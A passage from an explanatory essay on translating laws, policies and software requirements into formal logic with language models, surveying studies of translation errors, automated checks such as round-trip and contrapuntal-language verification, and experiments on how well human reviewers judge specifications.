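Here "siren" means that such a vehicle is approaching, and "stopped" means that the car has stopped at the edge of the road, away from any junction. Suppose a driver blocks an ambulance for a mile until it turns off, then parks at the roadside ten minutes later. "Stopped" is then true and "siren" is false, so the formula is satisfied. The formula replaces "as quickly as conditions permit" with "eventually", and does not require the car to stop while the ambulance is still behind it.

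The vocabulary caused most of the other problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had drawn up 352 atomic propositions from the driving code, but speeds and distances often had no proposition and were left out of the translation. The section on aggressive driving, which describes several kinds of dangerous behaviour, became G ¬aggressive_driving. This is a translation error because, unlike safe_distance, it omits detail that the law contains.

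Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) revisits four translations that a language model wrote in January 2024. Three contained errors that didn't stop the code from running, and the researchers found them only while preparing the paper. Current models would do better, but errors of this kind are easy to miss whichever model makes them.

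Results from tax law are similar. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that GPT-4o could analyse an inconsistency in the US tax code when an expert pointed it out, but struggled to find it alone. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models were far better at translating statutes and cases into Prolog without human-written examples. Their advantage could come from broader knowledge or from better logical reasoning.

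### Nine models on European law

A better translator may not help if the law is unsettled. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, asked nine frontier models to formalize ten provisions of EU law as trees of conditions. A language model matched the conditions across the trees, and a solver searched for cases in which two trees gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare, about half differed on at least one case.

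One disagreement was about Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI, including some systems that infer people's race from biometric data such as their faces. The ban has an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired data and law enforcement. The researchers' example was a system that police use to infer race, and that nobody uses to label or filter lawfully acquired data. Four models' formalizations prohibited the system because they treated lawful acquisition as a condition of the exception. Four others allowed it because they exempted any use in law enforcement. The European Commission's guidelines and a civil-society group also disagree with each other about how to read this clause.

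Another disagreement came from a plain mistake. Under EU consumer law, a seller who claims to have negotiated a contract term individually has to prove it. Kimi K2.5 did not treat a seller's failure to prove this as enough for the term to count as not individually negotiated, unless the seller had also drafted it in advance. Vernie and Grabmair could call this wrong because the directive is clear on the point, but they took no position on the disagreement over the AI Act.

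The models received only the text of each provision, without the official guidelines or court decisions that a lawyer would consult. With those documents, they would probably have made fewer mistakes and perhaps agreed more often. But the documents can't include rulings on questions that no court has decided. Even if all nine models had agreed on Article 5, a court could still decide otherwise.

### Amazon's refund checker

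Company policies should be easier to formalize, because the company that wrote the policy can usually decide what it means. Amazon sells a system called Automated Reasoning checks that turns such policies into logic and tests a chatbot's answers against them. An, Bayless and colleagues describe and evaluate it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Nearly all of them work at Amazon, so Amazon is evaluating its own product. The modified test set is not public.

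Their worked example is whether a senior with $35.40 can visit a park in the low season, given its price list. The ticket is $37.50 before discounts. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, the visit costs $35.75, which is too much. If the visitor buys $15 of park credit for $9, the discount falls to 25%, but the total is about $35.34, which the visitor can afford. The chatbot had answered that the money wasn't enough, and two Claude models wrongly accepted this. Amazon's system found both the case in which the visitor can enter and the case in which they can't. The narrow method works best on problems like this, where nothing depends on social practice.

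In the main test, the system judged 563 answers three times each, for 1,689 decisions, using policies that no person had reviewed. Amazon's headline figure is 99.4%, the share of decisions that were not wrong approvals. A system that rejected everything would score 100% on this measure. Amazon's system approved only 15% of the correct answers, and 10 of its 179 approvals were wrong, or about one in 18. Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading the policy directly and reasoning at length, approved 55% of the correct answers, and about one in 14 of its approvals was wrong. So translating into logic made each approval slightly more reliable, but the system refused many more correct answers. An and colleagues defend this trade-off for regulated industries, where a refused answer can go to staff but a wrong approval can cause real harm.

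People who know the subject can optionally review the formal policy, reading the rules in logic or in structured English. In a small case study on Ryanair's refund policy, several person-hours of review eliminated the two wrong approvals and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. The study had only 62 test questions, and only about a third of them were kept out of the review.

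The translation had missed exceptions stated in a different part of the policy from the general rule. One rule denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while another gave a refund to anyone the airline refused to board. The rules therefore contradicted each other when the airline refused to board a passenger and the flight operated. Marking the second rule as an exception to the first, as in Catala, would have solved this.

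Other problems were gaps in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it. The airline has to settle this, within the limits of European law on passengers' rights.

### Leaving the judgement to a model

Some newer systems keep the vague terms and ask a language model to judge them in each case. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) turns a company's rules on confidentiality agreements into logic and uses language models to answer narrow questions about a contract's clauses. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a system developed at the company Plurai, in which strong models turn a policy into a program once and small models then answer the program's yes-or-no questions.

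This moves the need for broad knowledge from the translation to the running system. The formula G (in_park → ¬vehicle) can be correct while the model that judges "vehicle" makes mistakes, and a proof about the formula doesn't cover that model. Training can also settle policy questions without anyone noticing. In SCOPE, people label a small initial set of examples, and a strong model labels the later ones by reading the policy. Where the policy is open-textured, that model's judgement becomes the rule unless someone at the company overrides it.

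### Whether harm can be specified

Some people argue that for "harm" no method could succeed. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no specification can capture harm completely. The argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. O is the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and I is the information in the specification. H(O) is the uncertainty about whether a case is harmful before anyone consults the specification, and I(O;I) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is this:

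I(O;I) < H(O)

By a standard identity, I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I), where H(O|I) is the uncertainty about harm that remains after consulting the specification. The theorem is therefore equivalent to H(O|I) > 0, which needs an argument. Young's proof sketch relies on the premise that harm is "external" to the specification and so contains information the specification lacks. If "external" means only that the facts about harm are outside the document, it doesn't follow that the document lacks any of that information, just as a note can contain the whole combination of a safe even though the combination is external to the note. If "external" means that the document always leaves something out, the proof assumes its conclusion.

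The gap can be zero. Suppose a pharmacy handles four equally common drug combinations, two of them harmful, so H(O) is 1 bit. A list that classifies all four correctly leaves no uncertainty, so I(O;I) is also 1 bit. If the list covers only one harmful and one harmless combination, the other two each have even odds of being harmful, so H(O|I) and I(O;I) are both half a bit.

Young also compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about the territory. But a specification only has to give the right answer to one question about each case.

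Young suggests measuring H(O) by how much people disagree about which cases are harmful, but disagreement and H(O) are different quantities. If everyone agreed on which 500 of 1,000 medical decisions were harmful, disagreement would be zero but H(O) would be 1 bit. If people disagree because their values differ, there may be no single true O for the specification to match. Young acknowledges that the proof relies on assumptions others could challenge and that treating harm as yes-or-no is a simplification.

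Part of the argument is still correct. If a specification does leave uncertainty about harm, no calculation from that specification alone can remove it, because I(O; f(I)) ≤ I(O; I) for any function f. A more powerful theorem prover therefore can't make up for missing information about what people count as harm, so someone has to supply more information or make a decision.

Hart also gives a better reason than Young's theorem does to expect such gaps. People meet cases that nobody foresaw, and they often haven't decided what they want until then. This makes a complete specification of harm very unlikely for an AI system that does many kinds of work, but it doesn't rule one out for a pharmacy with four combinations. Young's suggestion that physical harm may be easier to specify than psychological harm fits this view.

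An incomplete specification can still prevent harm. The pharmacy could refuse to dispense any combination that its list doesn't mark as harmless. This specification would be too strict, because it would forbid one harmless combination, but it would allow no harmful ones. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI rely on this kind of caution. The approach fails when refusing is also harmful. In Young's example, a hospital must treat either one severely injured patient or five with moderate injuries, so someone goes untreated either way.

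### Prediction and authority

A general model may become very good at predicting how people would judge such cases. A landlord could then use it to learn that a court would probably find three weeks without heating unreasonable. But the prediction doesn't settle the dispute, even if the model is nearly always right. The tenant can still go to court, and if the judge's decision differs from the prediction, the judge's decision stands.

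Consent shows the difference most clearly. Suppose a hospital requires G (operate → consented), and a model predicts with 99% accuracy which patients would agree to an operation. A patient nobody has asked has still not consented. "Consented" refers to something the patient does, so replacing it with "the patient would probably agree" would change the requirement.

The law sometimes authorizes people to act on a prediction. If a patient is unconscious and needs urgent treatment, doctors in many countries may act on what they believe the patient would want. Their authority comes from the law, not from the accuracy of their predictions. A company could likewise let a model decide which refund claims are reasonable, up to some amount. The specification should then record who delegated the decision, for which cases, and how a customer can appeal.

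The people with authority could also write the formal text themselves. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) considers laws for automated decisions that legislators would write directly in a formal language. The formula would be the law, so there would be no translation to get wrong. But a formula has an exact meaning only within its mathematics, and someone would still have to connect its terms to real life. If Parliament enacted G (in_park → ¬vehicle), a court would still have to decide whether the toy car is a vehicle.

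## Checking the translation by machine

Many faults in a formula don't depend on questions a court must decide, such as whether a toy car counts as a vehicle. A program can find some of these faults without knowing what the author meant. It can examine the formula in isolation, test it on examples, or compare it with a second translation of the same sentence.

### Too loose and too strict as sets

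Let I be the set of behaviours that people intend, and A the set that the specification allows. A behaviour can be a run of a lift, or a program's input together with its output. The two kinds of fault are then easy to define:

- The specification is too loose if A ⊄ I, meaning that it allows at least one behaviour nobody intended.
- The specification is too strict if I ⊄ A, meaning that it forbids at least one intended behaviour.

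The symbol ⊄ means "is not contained in". A correct specification has A = I. A specification can have both faults. For example, one that gives 6 as the square of 3 allows 6 and forbids 9.

Researchers usually describe these faults with the words "sound" and "complete", but they disagree about what each word means. In March 2026, Lahiri called a specification sound if it doesn't reject correct behaviour. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) calls that property completeness.

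| Property | As sets | Lahiri's word | Dai and colleagues' word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not too strict | I ⊆ A | sound | complete |
| Not too loose | A ⊆ I | complete | sound |

Under Lahiri's definition, a specification that allows everything is sound, while Dai and colleagues define the term so that one that forbids everything is sound. Readers told that a tool writes "sound" specifications therefore need to look up the paper's definition.

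### Grammar, contradictions and formulas that hold trivially

The simplest check is grammar. A parser rejects G (called → → here), and a program can also reject a signal name that isn't on the project's list. But grammatical formulas can still mean the wrong thing. Using all of LTLGuard's aids, Andresel and colleagues raised the share of grammatical formulas from 10% to 93% for the small model Mistral-7B, but only 38.5% had the right meaning. For Phi-3-Mini, sending the parser's error messages back to the model raised the grammatical share from 90% to 93%, but the share with the right meaning fell from 60% to 36%, so the messages may have done harm.

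A solver can also check whether several requirements contradict each other, by searching for a run that satisfies all of them. Andresel and colleagues give this example:

G (request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

A specification might require that every request leads to a grant, that no grant ever comes, and that at some point there is a request. No run satisfies all three parts, and the solver reports which ones conflict. The first two parts alone are compatible, because both hold in a run with no requests.

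A contradiction can come from the requirements or from the translation. When the researchers changed the wording of the second requirement to "no request shall be granted", the model wrote G ¬request instead of G ¬granted. The solver still reported a contradiction, but this one was between the second and third parts and came from the mistranslation. LTLGuard sends such conflicts back to the model so it can try to remove them. This makes sense for a mistranslation, but if the customer has asked for incompatible things, the model could hide the problem by changing what one of the requirements means.

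Some formulas hold trivially. G (open → (open ∨ moving)) is true of every run, so it requires nothing, and a solver can show this by establishing that no run violates it. Other formulas hold trivially only in a particular system. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a rule that every request must lead to an acknowledgement, in a system where no request ever occurs. To detect this, a model checker can replace "F acknowledged" with "false" in G (request → F acknowledged). If the system still satisfies the formula, the part about acknowledgements made no difference.

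*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an earlier finding by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications hold trivially when engineers first verify a new hardware design. They found that these cases always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the environment, but the check doesn't reveal which.

### A microwave oven that nobody could build

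Requirements can be free of contradictions and still be impossible to implement. A consistency check tests whether at least one run satisfies them, but a real system has to satisfy them for every permitted sequence of inputs from its surroundings. Researchers call a specification realizable if some system could do this.

Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, define this through "viable" states. With plainer names, their definition is:

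viable(s) ↔ ∀i (permitted(s, i) → ∃s′ (allowed(s, i, s′) ∧ viable(s′)))

A state s is viable if, for every permitted input i, the system can move to some next state s′ that the specification allows and that is also viable. The system must be able to keep responding this way forever. The specification is realizable if at least one allowed starting state is viable.

The researchers saw the need for this check when they set a class exercise. Six teams of graduate students wrote requirements for the parts of a microwave oven and used them to prove three safety properties of the whole oven. All six teams completed the proofs, but only one had written requirements that anyone could implement. One of the other teams had these two rules:

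- While the oven is cooking, the number of seconds left decreases.
- If nobody is pressing a button and the keypad is enabled, the number of seconds left doesn't change.

If the oven is cooking, the keypad is enabled and nobody touches it, the rules require the number to both decrease and stay the same. The tool's consistency check missed this conflict because the rules can all hold in a run where someone keeps pressing buttons. The proofs were valid, but they were based on rules that no oven could always follow.

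A consistency check would also miss the conflict in the military override formula if the X stayed in the repaired version, because the restrictions on radio emissions might never begin.

A realizability checker finds such conflicts without any information about ovens. Choosing the repair takes some knowledge of them, though very little in this case. Anyone who has used a microwave knows that the time counts down while nobody touches it, so the second rule is the one to change.

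### Common elements

None of these checks shows whether a specification is the one people wanted. To check that, a program needs some information about what they intended, and the easiest kind to provide is an example input with its correct output.

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, tested specifications in this way. One of the tasks was to find the elements that two lists a and b have in common. GPT-4 had written a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It had two conditions. One forbids repeats in the result, and the other is this:

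∀x (x ∈ result → (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b))

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". But it requires every element of the result to be common to a and b without requiring the result to include all the common elements, so an empty list satisfies it whatever a and b contain.

Lahiri's method gives the verifier a correct output, which the specification should allow, and then several altered versions of that output, which it should forbid. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct output is [4, 5], and one altered version is the empty list.

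| Output | Specification with → | Specification with ↔ |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | allows | allows |
| [6] | forbids | forbids |
| [4] | allows | forbids |
| [ ] | allows | forbids |

GPT-4's specification rejected only 60% of the altered outputs that Lahiri's program tried. Changing → to ↔ fixes this by requiring the result to contain exactly the common elements. The new specification still allows them in any order, which Lahiri considers acceptable.

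A short script can alter outputs without knowing what the lists are for, but someone has to supply the correct outputs and may get them wrong. In the same collection, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed the test. A failed test means that the example and the specification disagree, and a person has to work out which is wrong.

The method works very well with good examples. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that tests for 110 Dafny programs exposed every defect in the specifications, although a few required extra tests with outputs that the specification should forbid. These programs had clear correct answers. For the tenant's boiler, an example would be a past dispute and its verdict, and a program can't generate verdicts by altering numbers.

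### A vote on HumanEval/135

If there are no examples, a program can get several translations from a language model and use a solver to group the ones that are logically equivalent. It then picks a translation from the largest group.

Dai and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a task from HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems. Task 135 is to find the last position in a list where an item is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. They asked Qwen3.6-Flash, a fairly small model, for 30 formal specifications of the task. The most common wrong formula appeared 8 times, and the right one appeared 5 times.

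Write drop(i) for "item i is smaller than the one before it", last(r) for "no drop comes after position r", and r for the program's result. The two formulas are roughly these:

- **Wrong (8 of 30):** r = −1 ∨ (drop(r) ∧ last(r))
- **Right (5 of 30):** (r = −1 ∧ ¬∃i drop(i)) ∨ (drop(r) ∧ last(r))

The wrong formula is too loose because it allows −1 for every list. In [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the only drop is at position 1, counting from 0, so the program should return 1. A faulty program that skips position 1 returns −1, and the wrong formula accepts that result.

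Taking more samples wouldn't help. If the model keeps producing the same wrong formula 27% of the time and the right one 17% of the time, a larger vote is more likely to choose the wrong one. Voting removes only mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next.

### Into English and back

Another method translates the formula back into English, translates that English into logic again, and checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. If they are not equivalent, a language model judges which of the three translation steps went wrong first, and the system redoes that step and any that follow.

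Before repairs, 45% to 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the type of rule. After up to three rounds of repair, 79% to 86% passed. When GPT-5.2 translated and Claude identified the faulty step, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

A pass is harder to interpret, because the solver compares the first formula with one derived from it, and never with the original sentence. If the second and third steps are perfect, the check passes whatever formula the first step produced. Suppose someone asks for a lift that comes promptly, and the translator writes G (called → F here). The second step turns this into "whenever someone calls the lift, it eventually comes", and the third turns that back into the same formula. The check passes, although the first step left out the requirement that the lift come promptly. The wrong formula for HumanEval/135 would probably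 pass in the same way.

A faithful formula can also fail the check. A researcher who didn't know the results judged 25 of Claude's formulas. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful to the law, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. In those 8 cases, the error probably came from a step after the first formula. Claude's own diagnoses fit this, since for the traffic rules it blamed the last step in 55% of cases and the first in 25%.

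The method still seems to carry some information, perhaps because a sentence that is hard to translate once is hard to translate again. Amrollahi and colleagues also used a separate language model to compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. Rules that failed the round trip were 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to have a reconstruction that contradicted the original or seemed unrelated to it. About 16% of the rules that passed also had such a reconstruction. This second comparison is a useful addition because, unlike the first, it involves the original sentence. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) develops the idea further by checking whether each clause of the original has a counterpart in the reconstruction, and vice versa.

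### Two languages for one task

Dai and colleagues try to stop a model from repeating a habitual mistake by making it write the specification in two differently structured languages. They call these contrapuntal languages, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies.

For example, one language might have a phrase for "if the door is open, then …" and another for "the car is stationary". The other language might have "if … then …" and separate phrases for "the door is open" and "the car is stationary". Both can express "if the door is open, then the car is stationary", but the first needs two phrases and the second needs three, so the model can't copy the structure of one version into the other.

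The system builds such languages automatically for each task:

1. The model writes ten ordinary specifications, which may be wrong.
2. A program cuts them into fragments, and each fragment becomes a phrase in one of the new languages. A solver chooses the cuts so that both languages can express all ten specifications, but never with the same structure.
3. The model translates the task ten times into each language.
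4. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

On HumanEval/135, this method accepted the right formula. Dai and colleagues compared it with the other methods on 161 HumanEval tasks and 175 harder problems from programming competitions. They counted a specification as correct if it allowed all the reference outputs and ruled out at least one output of every faulty program they tried. The table averages their results for Qwen3.6-Flash, with and without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.4 mini.

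| Method | HumanEval: accepted specifications that were correct | HumanEval: tasks with an accepted specification | Competitions: accepted specifications that were correct | Competitions: tasks with an accepted specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 32% | – | 19% | – |
| Round trip | 49% | 65% | 28% | 52% |
| Vote | 52% | 73% | 43% | 49% |
| Contrapuntal languages | 60% | 30% | 57% | 9% |

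Contrapuntal languages gave the most reliable results, but about two in five accepted specifications were wrong, and the method accepted no specification for 91% of the competition problems. Dai and colleagues reasonably defend this caution. The model's first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of the HumanEval tasks and 13% of the competition problems, so the other methods must often have accepted wrong ones. But the methods accepted specifications for different tasks, so part of the contrapuntal method's advantage in reliability may come from skipping hard problems.

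The direct evidence that the model makes different mistakes in the two languages is weaker. When two HumanEval specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time if they were in the same language and 22% of the time if they were in different ones. For the competition problems, the rate fell from 10% to 6%. Larger models would probably get more of the tasks right, but it isn't clear whether they would gain as much from the second language.

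Disagreement between the languages can also reveal an ambiguous task. HumanEval/154 asks whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word, but doesn't specify the answer when the word to look for is empty. Only the person who set the task can decide that case. In ordinary logic, 13 of the 22 valid specifications required "true" for it and only 2 required "false", so a vote among them would have hidden the ambiguity. In one of the new languages, 8 of 10 required "false", while in the other all 10 required "true".

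### Mistakes that translators share

Using different models instead of one removes fewer mistakes than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies.

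Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose both are right on 65 of 100 multiple-choice questions and both are wrong on 20. If they give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 20, then 12 of their 77 agreements are wrong, or about 16%. If they chose their wrong answers at random, it would be about 9%. A formula can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so models should agree on a wrong formula by chance less often, but many models still share common misreadings.

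A single model's agreement with itself can be even weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 answers to each question from a range of models. In one set of results on difficult science questions, the answers mostly agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those the shared answer was wrong.

Agreement also means little if the translators share their inputs. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested this with the numerical conditions that decide who may join a clinical trial, such as age limits. One model wrote a specification, another wrote a program, and Dafny checked whether the two always gave the same answer. When both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, 50 of 52 documents passed. When the specification and program were each written directly from the text, they matched on only 59% of documents, even with the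 same model writing both. The figure was 79% for documents with up to three conditions and 15% for those with eight or more. With a newer pair of models, the overall figure was only 34%.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions, because Maji told one model to read literally and the other to consider what the doctors intended. Even so, the contrast with the shared list is striking. A shared dictionary, like the one for satellite software, can create the same false agreement. In one of Maji's cases, the second model passed by calling the first model's specification instead of working out its own conditions. Maji had no correct answers for comparison, so the experiment couldn't show which model was right when they disagreed.

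*FOL-Proof*, a 2026 system, uses fixed rules to derive possible readings of a sentence, then checks whether a model's formula is equivalent to one of them, rather than comparing models with each other. It certifies the formula if it finds a match, and can abstain if the result is inconclusive. The rules are unlikely to share a language model's biases. But a certificate shows only that the formula matches a possible reading of the sentence. If the rules derived both readings of the pump requirement, the system would certify either formula, including the one that lets an overheating motor keep running.

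A specification based on a false belief about the world can pass all of these checks. The A320's rule for reverse thrust was clear, consistent and easy to implement, and translating it into English and back would have preserved it. Engineers who believed that a landed aircraft compresses both shock absorbers would also have written examples that agreed with the rule.

### Which knowledge the checks can replace

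These checks are narrow tools that make up for some of a translator's weaknesses in logic. They help less with the mistakes that good language models still make. For example, the formula that failed to forbid overrides during radio restrictions is grammatical, consistent, realizable and not trivial. The models made similar mistakes, so a vote among them could easily have gone wrong too. A single example run in which the system permits an override during the restrictions would have exposed the fault, because anyone who had read the original sentence could have rejected that run.

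The checks can also turn a vague worry into a specific question. An engineer asked whether the microwave's requirements are right may have nothing useful to say, but can immediately answer whether the time should change when nobody touches the keypad. A translator then needs to know less in advance, because the solver finds the case that matters. But a solver can only find cases that its formulas can describe, so it won't find the case of a child opening the door if the specification doesn't mention a door.

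In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) used FRET to formalize 146 requirements for a robot that helps people to dress, and checked whether the results were realizable. They still needed about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot to settle unclear requirements. In one requirement, "timely" became 5 ticks of the system's clock, and in another, 30 seconds. The expert chose such limits from experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. A solver might have rejected a limit that conflicted with another requirement, but the researchers couldn't have used it to find out how long a person can comfortably wait while partly dressed.

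## Checking the translation by people

A solver can't determine how long a person can wait half dressed, so the narrow approach leaves such questions to human reviewers. It also relies on them to catch the translator's mistakes.

A reviewer has to judge whether the behaviours a specification allows (A) match the behaviours people intend (I). Working out A is a matter of logic, and a program can often do it, but only people can say what belongs to I. In experiments, reviewers do worst when they have to work out A by reading the specification.

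### Capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for a robot playing capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which adds times and measurements to operators like those of LTL. For example, G[0,30] (distance > 1) means the robot stays more than one square from an opponent for the first 30 steps.

Participants saw a map and a set of rules for a robot. The robot could take any route that obeyed the rules, and it won by bringing a flag home without getting too close to an opponent. Participants decided whether the robot would always win, would lose on some permitted route, or had no route that obeyed the rules. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for right answers.

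On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that a win was guaranteed would have scored about 50%.

Participants saw the rules in three formats: a formula, indented English with one condition per line, and a decision tree. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so they had trouble with more than the symbols.

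Training helped a little. The 13 people who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but their scores varied widely. They were also very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being understandable to people. Siu and colleagues had also found 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, none of which reported testing that claim on people.

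Participants usually recognized rules that guaranteed a win, but they also usually approved rules that allowed a loss, and most of the errors were of this dangerous kind. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. A winning route shows only that A and I overlap. To show that the rules are too loose, a reviewer has to find a route that obeys them and loses.

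This test was demanding because participants had to consider every possible route. People wouldn't have to do this in practice, because "the robot wins" is easy to formalize and a model checker could then search for a losing route. Human judgement is needed when nobody has yet formalized what people want. But a reviewer who reads a formula for a lift also has to imagine the runs it allows, without a program to identify the bad ones.

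### Making people show their work

In *STL*, a follow-up with the same short title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make reviewers search harder. They gave each of 55 people ten sets of rules for a similar game. One group only read the rules. Two other groups had to draw three winning routes before answering that the robot would always win, or one losing route before answering that it might not. For one of these two groups, a program also checked that each route obeyed the rules.

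| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with a program checking them | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. After Hurley and colleagues excluded those who gave up, each group had only 13 to 15 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This is not clearly better than the 45% in the earlier study, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three, and guessing would have scored 50%.

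Drawing three winning routes may have encouraged the mistake it was meant to prevent. The rules are too loose if they allow even one losing route, and they may do so however many winning routes people draw. When the rules allowed a loss, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. They understood what the rules allowed but hadn't found a losing route.

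One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether lawyers, auditors and others who look for loopholes for a living do better than experts in logic. They also suggest that software could find the awkward cases and show them to the reviewer.

### Misreading the operators

Reviewers can also misunderstand individual operators. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) studied students and researchers in four rounds over two years. It tested whether they could translate between LTL and English in both directions, and whether they could tell if a particular run satisfies a formula. They made the most errors when translating English into LTL, and researchers who worked with formal methods or robotics made mistakes similar to the students'.

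One misconception concerns U. Some people wrote formulas like this:

(x U y) ∧ F y

The second half is unnecessary because x U y already requires y to happen at some point. *Little Tricky Logic* notes that adding it suggests the writer thinks x could continue forever without y. The formula is still correct, so marking answers only right or wrong would not reveal the misconception. The spacecraft experts whose formula required the GPS signal to return eventually may have had the same misconception. If so, a second expert who shared it would have approved their formula.

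The results are mildly encouraging for human review, since reviewers read formulas more often than they write them. But someone who can translate a formula into English hasn't necessarily noticed which behaviors it permits.

### Structured English that readers misunderstand

Structured English is supposed to solve this problem by giving reviewers ordinary sentences with exact meanings. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested whether readers understand such sentences as intended. They showed people timing diagrams with sentences from a pattern language used for car requirements, and asked whether each diagram satisfied the sentence. The analysis covers 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, who each answered 68 questions.

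People with no training in the language got 75% right, and those with some training got 79%. Guessing would have scored 50%. The averages hide large differences between sentence templates:

| Template, after "it is always the case that" | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| R holds | 99% |
| if R holds, then S holds after at most T seconds | 76% |
| R holds after at most S seconds | 71% |
| if R holds for at least S seconds, then T holds afterwards | 60% |
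| once R becomes satisfied and holds for at most S seconds, then T holds afterwards | 53% |

"Afterwards" was meant to require T immediately after the trigger, for at least a short time. A reader could reasonably think that T may come later, or that it must then last forever.

"After at most" is worse, because its meaning varies within the language. In "the light is on after at most 2 seconds", the light has to stay on once the 2 seconds have passed. In "if someone presses the button, then the light is on after at most 2 seconds", a brief flash is enough. Henkel and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to an oversight in extending the language. A reviewer who correctly learned the phrase from the first example would misread the second.

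Scores correlated fairly strongly with experience in formal logic (0.65), but not significantly with experience in requirements engineering. Reading these sentences correctly seems to take knowledge of logic more than knowledge of cars. This result counts against the hope that engineers who know the subject can check structured English without further training.

### Programmers who approve wrong conditions

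The best available estimate of how many faults reviewers catch comes from ordinary programming. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw short functions, each with a condition that a language model had written about the result, and judged whether the condition was correct. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct conditions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

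Programmers did worst on an incorrect condition for a function that returns the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return [1]. The condition compares that result with [1, 1], which keeps the repeat from the first list, so it rejects the right answer. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this condition noticed that it was wrong, although working through this example would have been enough to show the error.

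For the same function, 92% of programmers accepted the correct condition. Kaufman and Murali call a condition correct if it isn't too strict, meaning that it never rejects a right result. Like GPT-4's specification for common elements, this one is too loose because it always accepts an empty list. Programmers separately rated how completely each condition described the function, and for the correct conditions these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of bugs that a condition could detect. So the 49% measures how often programmers notice that a condition is too strict. They may be no better at noticing that one is too loose, which is the more common fault in specifications that language models write.

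Explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit. Programmers did worse with explanations that left out part of the condition than with exact ones, and they were more confident with these incomplete explanations than with none. More experienced programmers were not measurably more accurate.

Programmers who correctly rejected a condition also spent longer on it than those who wrongly accepted one, averaging 123 seconds compared with 97. In ten further sessions, people who thought aloud as they worked often tried an example that would break the condition, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. A tool that supplies such an example first could help people who don't suspect a fault.

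### Errors by experts

Specialists who work on specifications also make these mistakes. In the collection that included GPT-4's specification for common elements, Lahiri's automatic tests found five errors that the people labelling the specifications had missed. Three specifications had the wrong label, and two were inconsistent because of copying errors.

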